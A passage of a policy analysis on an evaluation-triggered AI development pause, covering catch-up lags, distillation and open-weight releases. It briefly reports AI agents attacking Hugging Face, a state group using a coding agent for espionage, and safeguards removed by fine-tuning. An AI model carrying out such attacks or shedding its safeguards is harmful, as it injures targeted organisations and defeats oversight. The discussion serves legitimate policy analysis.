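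### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Governments have used a catch-up allowance before, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Poorer countries used few of these chemicals, but their use was likely to grow because they wanted refrigerators too. They also did not want to bear the cost of a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

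Article 5 of the treaty allowed developing countries to delay their obligations by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. They had to stay below that level during the delay, so they could not use the extra years to expand without limit. An AI agreement could also combine a time-limited exemption with a ceiling, which would remove the main weakness of an exemption on its own.

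The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy or sell. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996 and developing countries did so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

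An AI pause could copy all three parts, with delayed duties for followers, trade limits on non-participants and safety assistance for those that joined. But the ozone treaty had several advantages that an AI agreement would lack.

Developing countries gained no lead by making CFCs for another ten years, because they were using an old technology while richer countries moved to substitutes. An AI developer that kept training for another six months could overtake companies that had stopped, and the improved model might help it build the next one. Ozone loss also depended on total emissions, so small users could continue for a while without undoing the benefit. But a single AI model that helps someone make a pathogen could cause the harm that the pause was meant to prevent.

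Trade limits would also cover less of the problem than they do for CFCs, because customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs at the border but anyone can download published model weights. Chips are the nearest equivalent because they are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. No comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run.

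The last difference is one that governments could change. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining, which gave it a reason to join. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so China would face limits on chips whether or not it accepted limits on training, and the chip limits would give it no reason to accept. MIRI's draft treaty is closer to the Montreal model because it makes the right to buy chips depend on membership.

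## How far behind the outsiders are, and whether they depend on the leaders

Whether outsiders would take the lead during a partial pause depends on how far behind they are when the leaders stop and how fast they advance afterwards. Several organisations have measured the lag, and most put Chinese and open-weight developers four to eight months behind. Nobody has measured how fast they would advance during a pause, because the leaders have never stopped for long. Estimates have to start from how much of the outsiders' progress comes from the leaders.

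### The measured lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI used it in October 2025 to compare open-weight models with the frontier, and Epoch AI (2026) repeated the comparison in May for the period since January. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In July it followed with an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model from June. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The newest figure, from 16 October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

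| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models, general ability, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | CAISI | 6 months |
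| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The average lag for Chinese models is longer than the averages for open-weight models, even though most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The averages cover different periods, and in 2023 and 2024 some of the leading open-weight models were American, such as Meta's Llama.

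CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then estimates how long ago the best American models had the ability that a Chinese model has now.

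Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used its own suite, which it had fixed in advance and which included private tests, and found V4 Pro no better than GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96% on a set of public mathematics problems, close to every American model's score. But on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, so the eight-month estimate is probably nearer the truth.

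Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, an ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 158.2, which falls within that interval. An average over several models is more reliable than any single comparison.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, compared very differently with American models depending on the skill tested. When Moonshot announced it in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in cyber ability. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, the strongest American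 models built an exploit that could take full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leaders. The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks, but cyber ability is closer than front-end coding to the abilities that would trigger a pause.

UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, which require a model to plan over many steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its results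 may slightly underrate them. The Decoder describes a separate study by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind on cyber tasks.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so its figures show a narrowing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each period. They found a lag of 8.5 months for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and 4.8 to six months for the agents that followed. They describe this as halving with each period, though six months is about 70% of 8.5. But Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months to four, and its October figure for cyber is also towards the longer end of UK AISI's range.

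### Why the lag at the start of a pause may be longer

Each lag in the table gives the number of months since the frontier was at the follower's current level. During a pause the leaders' level stays fixed, so the relevant measure is how long the follower will take to reach it.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, estimates both. Looking backwards, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forwards, the trend for Chinese models as a group would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released that model to selected partners. The separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu would reach it in about nine months. These forecasts rely on the blogger's own conversion of Mythos Preview's score to the ECI scale, and on Chinese progress continuing at its recent rate.

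The two lags differ because the frontier moves in jumps and Mythos Preview was a large one. Epoch AI's figures show the same pattern. Open models were four months behind on average, but the gap in ability was 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By scaling01's estimates, Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year and Zhipu 16.2, so Moonshot would need about seven months to gain 8 points and Zhipu about six.

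A pause triggered by an evaluation is likely to begin just after a jump in ability, because a model fails a test its predecessors passed when it reaches a new level of ability. That model may also be unreleased. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 only 218 days after it finished training the model. Lags based on release dates leave this time out.

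If a pause kept the leaders from deploying the failed model, a follower would need to match only their older products to compete for customers, but it would have to match the failed model to create the same danger.

### What followers take from the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, describes how companies can stay close to rivals with ten times as much computing power by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Copying and training on outputs mainly help a follower catch up, and only inventing better methods lets it overtake the leaders.

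Copying methods is easier than finding them, partly because a breakthrough proves that something can be done. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built similar models, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

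Ho doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. In a pause, the leaders would not advance while followers trained. The announcement of a failed test could also help followers at the start of a pause by revealing which ability a model of that size can acquire. A ban on publishing research would hide new methods, but followers could keep working through the old ones.

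Staff can take methods with them when they change jobs, but few seem to take methods from the US to China. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices. Staff move more easily between American companies, as Schulman's path from OpenAI to Thinking Machines shows. A long pause might increase this movement, because researchers who wanted to keep training frontier models would have a reason to join a company that had not paused.

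The largest dispute is about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running campaigns to copy its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, according to NDTV Profit. The NDTV Profit report includes no response from the three companies. OpenAI and American officials have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot.

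Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the numbers are its own. They measure how much the accused companies used Claude, not how much their models improved. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that called for a "commanding lead", cites two Chinese sources in support. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut.

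Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Claude. That is well above the 4 billion or so it estimates are needed to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model. The gains vary by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model of roughly similar size from Alibaba's Qwen family, that model scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, against 72%. Much smaller models kept far less of R1's ability. Ho guesses that across a wide range of abilities, distillation lets a follower use several times less computing power, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

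Distillation also can't take a follower past the model it copies. Ho adds that reasoning ability usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, which followers have to do themselves. Leaders could also keep their best models private, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. If a pause stopped the release of a failed model but left older ones on sale, followers could distill only the older ones.

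*2028* describes another form of dependence, in which Chinese developers use American models as research assistants, for example to write code for training their own models. This would continue through a pause for as long as the leaders kept selling access, and it would help a follower more if its own models were weaker.

Anthropic claims in a paper that ending distillation and China's evasion of chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is an estimate of how much Chinese developers depend on the US, but it combines the effects of two policies, so it cannot show how much of their progress comes from distillation.

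### What Chinese developers do on their own

Chinese developers have also invented methods that others use. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek: multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, a training method that scores a model's answers against one another. Ho suggests that a shortage of computing power encourages such work, because a company with small training runs loses less when an experiment fails.

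More recent evidence comes from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as the next largest open-weight model. Training a model that size takes considerable engineering skill, wherever the data comes from. According to scaling01, it equals Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that speeds up research. Its first place in web design is hard to explain by distillation alone, because there was no better model to imitate, although a company could combine what it learned from several models.

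Still, the larger inventions have mostly come from the leaders. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google, which both have a great deal of computing power, with modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. No Chinese model has led the ECI since 2023. Testing new ideas takes computing power too, and most of what AI companies spend on computing power goes to experiments. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap with the US may be widening.

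scaling01 calculates that Chinese progress has recently been faster than American progress on one popular index. This does not show that Chinese companies are independent of the leaders, because catching up is easier than leading, and the result is equally consistent with copying well and with inventing. The calculation also covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers would slow down but not stall if the leaders stopped. The slowdown would probably be mild at first and sharper as they approached the level where the leaders had stopped, as in Gan's model of diffusion.

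### Falling costs and new entrants

New entrants start with no model, so their lag depends on how soon they have enough computing power to build one. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that computing needs fall threefold each year. At that rate, matching the frozen frontier would take 58% of the original computing power after six months, a third after 12 and a ninth after 24. A company with a third of the leaders' computing power would have to wait a year. One with a tenth would have to wait about 25 months, or about 13 if distillation cut the requirement by a further factor of three.

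Followers have sometimes beaten this rate. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek matched the ECI score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025, three months after its release, with about an eighth of the computing power. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, then less than six months old, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's computing power. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and none of these figures include the computing power used for experiments. But they suggest that followers need much less computing power than leaders, even after accounting for general progress in the field.

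Using a model of a given ability gets cheaper as well. UK AISI compared the cost of using two models on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may not reflect what it costs to run the models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

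A pause would probably slow the fall in costs, because some of that fall comes from the leaders' research. How much it would slow depends on whether the pause stops the leaders from improving their training methods, and on whether any improvements leak out.

Money can help a developer catch up faster. Meta hired heavily for a new AI lab in 2025, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which matched the ECI score Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Meta already had enormous computing power and years of experience, so an ordinary start-up could not expect to do the same. But a rich company outside the agreement could be a more immediate problem than a Chinese one.

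### How long the lead would last

Suppose a follower normally progresses as fast as the leaders and is *L* months behind when they stop. If it then progresses at a fraction *f* of that pace, it closes *f* months of the gap each month. After *P* months the lead is *L* − *fP* months, and the follower catches up after *L*/*f* months. The leaders stay ahead through a pause of *P* months only if *f* is below *L*/*P*.

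With a lag of four months, a follower moving at half pace catches up after eight. A 12-month pause preserves the lead only if *f* is below 1/3, and a 24-month pause only if it is below 1/6. The table adds two longer lags, the seven-month average for Chinese models and the 11 months that scaling01 expected them to need to reach Mythos Preview. Its 19% column uses the share of progress that comes from the follower's own research in Gan's main case. That is the pace that would remain if the follower lost everything it took from the leaders on the first day of the pause.

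| Lag | Months to draw level at full pace | At half pace | At 19% | Lead survives 12 months if *f* is below | Lead survives 24 months if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 21 | 33% | 17% |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 37 | 58% | 29% |
| 11 months | 11 | 22 | 58 | 92% | 46% |

The 19% column is too favourable to the leaders, because followers would keep what they had already copied and could still learn from models on sale. In Gan's model, where the follower can still draw on the frozen leader, it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, so its average pace is half the usual. Epoch AI's guess about distillation gives a similar figure. If losing distillation cut a follower's effective computing power by a factor of three to five, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the follower would work at 45% to 58% of its usual pace. This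 estimate treats a saving in training as if it were extra capacity for research, so it is a rough guide at best.

If outsiders advanced at half pace, the leaders would still be ahead after a six-month pause as long as the outsiders' lag was more than three months. Every general lag in the table of measurements is longer than that except the earliest, which is exactly three months. For a 12-month pause, the lag would have to exceed six months, which is close to most of the estimates for Chinese models, and for a 24-month pause it would have to exceed a year. The case for a short pause is therefore fairly safe, unlike the case for a long one, and the measurements are too uncertain to show whether the leaders would stay ahead through a 12-month pause.

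Catching up with the leaders is also easier than passing them. Once a follower reaches the level where the leaders paused, it has little left to copy and may progress more slowly than the formula implies. But its own models get better at helping with research as they improve, and its computing power may grow during the pause, depending on how well chip controls work.

If the leaders slow to a fraction *g* of their usual pace, a follower that is *L* months behind and moving at a fraction *f* of that usual pace catches up after *L*/(*f* − *g*) months. With a lag of four months and leaders at half pace, a follower at full pace catches up in eight months, one at three-quarters pace catches up in 16, and one at half pace never does. Slower leaders also produce less to copy, so *f* would probably fall along with *g*.

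### What evidence would fix *f*

The nearest thing to a frozen frontier so far came after GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues note that the best models did not improve much on it until September 2024, because OpenAI's next releases were meant to be cheaper and faster. DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, but by then OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models. Followers reached the level of GPT-4o but did not find the way past it, which suggests a low *f* beyond the frontier. This is only one case, though, from a time when Chinese developers were newer and OpenAI was still doing the research that led to o1.

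Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have been a better test of whether Chinese developers depend on the leaders' outputs. If they reached the model's level on schedule without being able to query it, access to those outputs would matter less than Anthropic claims. But in June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, so followers lacked access to a model of that class for only about two months. scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Zhipu would reach that level in late December.

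A laboratory could measure how much distillation helps by training two models with the same computing power, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and testing both on private benchmarks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on distillation's benefit because the developers changed other things too. Controlled experiments would not measure what developers gain by copying the leaders' methods or hiring their staff.

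Cutting off access would be another way to test whether followers depend on the leaders. If American companies closed the fraudulent accounts and the ECI scores of Chinese models kept rising by 14 to 16 points a year, followers would look largely independent. A sharp slowdown would suggest dependence, unless chip controls tightened at the same time.

The leaders' restraint in autumn 2026 has not yet produced such evidence. Chinese developers released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's call to slow down, according to NDTV Profit. That count does not measure the models' ability, and the companies could draw on everything the leaders had already released. If American developers stayed at one level for six months or more, independently scoring each new Chinese model on private tests would give the first direct measurement of *f*.

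## What open-weight releases do to a pause

The measured lags estimate how long a follower needs to train a comparable model of its own. When a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can skip that wait. A newcomer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might need two years to match the frontier during a pause, but it could download a frontier model if somebody published one.

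### Why a pause cannot reach published weights

Under the 2023 scheme, every step a developer is supposed to take after a failed test requires control over the model, which the developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

A pause can't cut off access to models whose weights are already public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licence terms are a weak substitute for cutting off access. Meta's licence banned military uses, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

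Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the model further until it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss this. A company that hosts its model can also watch for abuse and close accounts, which it cannot do for a downloaded copy. If the developer worked out during a pause how to make the model safe, the fix would reach only the copies it still controlled and those whose users chose to install it.

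Other developers can also keep working on an open-weight model. PBS reported that Anysphere, the American start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that one of its products was based on an open model from Moonshot. If Moonshot had paused, Anysphere could have gone on improving its own version.

Some control remains after an open-weight release. The developer can stop training the model's successor, and the largest models are hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most people would have to rent access from a cloud company. A cloud company that supported the pause could refuse to host the model.

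### When the release happens

Kimi K3 shows how little time there can be to act on a safety assessment before a model's weights are public. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model and opened hosted access on 16 July, then published the weights on 27 July. British and American government testers published their joint assessment on 23 July. If the assessment had reported a dangerous ability, Moonshot would have had four days to hold the weights back.

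Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report an assessment in which Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A pause cannot stop people from using a model whose weights were released before the pause was triggered. Suppose another company's model had failed a cyber test in September and the pause had also covered Kimi K3 as a similar model. Moonshot could have closed its hosted service, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Other companies would have withdrawn similar models from their customers while anyone with enough chips could have kept using Kimi K3. How much this matters depends on the ability that triggered the pause. Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders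 at building browser exploits, so its release would have done little to weaken a pause over that ability. But users may make a released model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools.

A non-participant's release during the pause does more damage, because the non-participant has had time to catch up. If it published the weights of a model at the leaders' level, every other outsider would reach that level at once. The leaders would then have to plan around the best open model rather than how far behind each outsider was. A non-participant that caught up but kept its weights private could still monitor its users and withdraw the model.

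A participant that leaves can publish immediately, since it may already have the failed model or a similar one. A notice period like the one Finke suggested for treaties would not prevent this, because a company could publish an existing model on the day it gave notice. An agreement would need a ban on publication that outlasted membership. Even then, a court could punish a company for breaking the ban but could not undo the release.

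A company that left a pause to win the AI race would probably keep its best model private. Releasing the weights would make more sense for a company that had fallen behind, since giving away a strong model reduces what rivals can charge for theirs.

### When withholding a model helps

Daniel Commey's paper asks whom a developer delays by keeping a model private. His model has three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, which can steal weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign one.
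- Opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders, meaning the many organisations and software maintainers that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses.

If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_S a year and defenders at λ_D. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43 years.

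The chance that group *i* is still without a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ_i t). If the model would give that group a capability worth q_i, immediate release raises its expected capability at that date by

ΔC_i = q_i e^(−λ_i t)

With a q of 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders', so withholding the model would hold the defenders back more. Commey's main condition is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. When adversaries find substitutes more slowly than defenders, with λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders, so withholding mainly delays adversaries.

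The condition is not enough to decide whether to publish. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so a release gives them almost all of it, and nobody can undo the release. Commey therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies, first at the baseline and then across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Net welfare at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
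|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through a hosted or gated service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when he widens them. The direction of the effects is more useful than the shares. Controlled access is best in 38% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in its highest quarter, compared with 2.5% in its lowest, and it does worse when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes quickly.

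A pause could work like the policy that gives defenders the model first, if the developer of the failed model shared it with selected defenders. The 2023 scheme isolates the failed model, so it would need an exception for this. Defenders gain a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If they do so at a rate of μ a year and the private period lasts τ years, the probability is

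μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

At Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. If open releases by rivals cut the adversaries' average wait to three months, the success rate falls to about 37%.

Commey also considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute, for example because a foreign developer has published one. Withholding another model no longer affects what that state can do. Releasing the model with safeguards is then better than controlling it if

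Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year by using the model, Δb is the other yearly benefit, and Δm is the extra opportunistic misuse. ΔI is the one-time expected loss from being unable to recall the model, and ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 a year at the baseline. If the left side is smaller, withholding is still better, because it keeps the model from opportunists.

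This result supports participants who complain that their restraint is pointless once a rival has published its model, but only if that model is good enough at the dangerous task. Kimi K3 could substitute for the leaders' models in front-end coding but not in building exploits. The result also applies only to models that already exist, so it gives no reason to resume training a more capable one.

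### Sharing everything to end the race

Openness could also slow developers down, according to the model of three racing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe over the period, before a lab will accept the delay. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, while a common rule for all labs would require 0.25.

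Most of the difference, 7.5 points, arises because a lab that delays gives up some of its chance of winning the commercial prize. The other 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from one shared frontier. Extra research by one lab then brings everyone's arrival forward and gives that lab no head start, so the 7.5 points disappear. The extra research also changes the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so each lab faces the same trade-off between them as under a common rule, and the 0.5 points disappear too. On average, labs cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule.

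Gan treats this as a benchmark and names three ways in which real releases fall short of it. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. Labs can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, a factor the model leaves out. Sharing findings only among domestic labs would require a way to keep foreigners out.

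Kimi K3's release was far from this benchmark. Moonshot published the finished weights, whereas the labs Gan describes publish their findings as they make them. Open-weight developers often don't release their training data and code. A foreign lab that read everyone else's findings and published none of its own would have the shared knowledge plus its own private findings, so the race would resume.

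The result also covers only the danger that labs lose control of their own systems, not misuse by people who download them, so it is compatible with Alaga and Schuett's advice to stop publishing related research during a pause.

### The releasers' case

Supporters of open weights argue that users need models nobody can take away. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable became available abroad again on 1 July.

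Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude that a country that relies on foreign hosted models can lose access to them within days, and that open weights are a hedge against this. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), thinks Chinese open models will be an attractive back-up for some applications. A coordinated pause would strengthen the case for open weights, because a group of American companies restricting access after a failed test would look much like the June order to a foreign hospital or ministry.

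The argument that open-weight models help defenders rests partly on the response to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. On 24 July a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models create single points of failure because outsiders cannot inspect them.

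Cost and control over data matter too. Meta reported that running its Llama 3.1 model cost developers about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o, though Meta benefits from wide use of its models. Commey notes that both sides have commercial interests, since closed developers protect their subscription income and open developers do not bear the consequences of misuse.

Most of these arguments support having good open models, but not publishing the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier and still met Hugging Face's needs. Woodward and Rogoyski say that much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need a frontier model. Outside evaluators can scrutinize a model that stays on its developer's servers, although the developer then decides who gets access. Incident responders could get a vetted private copy or, as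 Commey suggests, an emergency mode on hosted models.

### The case against release at the frontier

People already misuse open models. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

People misuse closed models as well, but the company running a closed model may be able to detect and disrupt the misuse, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group got Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic ran the service, so it could detect the campaign and disrupt it.

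Özcan and colleagues concede that no open-weight model has yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse. They do not take this as evidence of safety, because new models are more capable and the first clear harm might come from one that is already public. As an example of inconsistent standards, they note that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution may achieve little if another publishes a similar model, although DeepSeek's model was not necessarily as dangerous, since general benchmarks do not test whether a model can help make weapons.

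The case against release is much stronger for a model that has just failed a dangerous capability test than for open models in general. The test has identified a specific danger, adequate substitutes are least likely to exist at the frontier, and a developer that wrongly withholds the weights can still release them later.

### Openness by tier

Özcan and colleagues propose testing how dangerous a model is to decide how openly it can be released. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could stay open. Models above a threshold that still had clear scientific value would be released only to verified researchers, the way medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict patient data. Other users could work with the model in a controlled environment without obtaining its weights. They accept that some future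 models might be too dangerous for any level of open release.

Release tiers would fit an evaluation-triggered pause well. A model that failed a test would go into a closed tier, and companies that publish weights could keep publishing weaker models. They would have less reason to stay out of the pause than if it banned all publication of weights.

However, someone has to run the tests before the weights are published, and the time between announcement and publication varies. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing the model in 2019. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3, and Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published weights on the day they announced a model. A rule requiring several months of hosted access before the weights are published would give testers time, and the developer could still withdraw the model during that period.

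Capability alone may also be the wrong basis for a tier. Commey argues that equally capable models can justify different decisions if one has substitutes and the other does not, and he would reopen a decision whenever a new foreign model appeared. This is sensible for a single release, but if every developer followed it, one careless publication would lower the standard for the rest. Verified access also has a weakness, because a single researcher could make a restricted release public by leaking the weights. Techniques that make safeguards hard to remove could help, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as early-stage.

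### Whether the US can keep Chinese models out

Tiers would not bind a Chinese developer that rejected them, though the US could try to restrict its models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

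Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot said the model's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

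Within the American industry, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them. The Week's *AI* reported that a coalition of smaller companies argued that restrictions would weaken the American start-ups that use the models without stopping the models from spreading. OpenAI told the New York Times that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

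The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Its framework for cooperation on models before release, which Axios described in August, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

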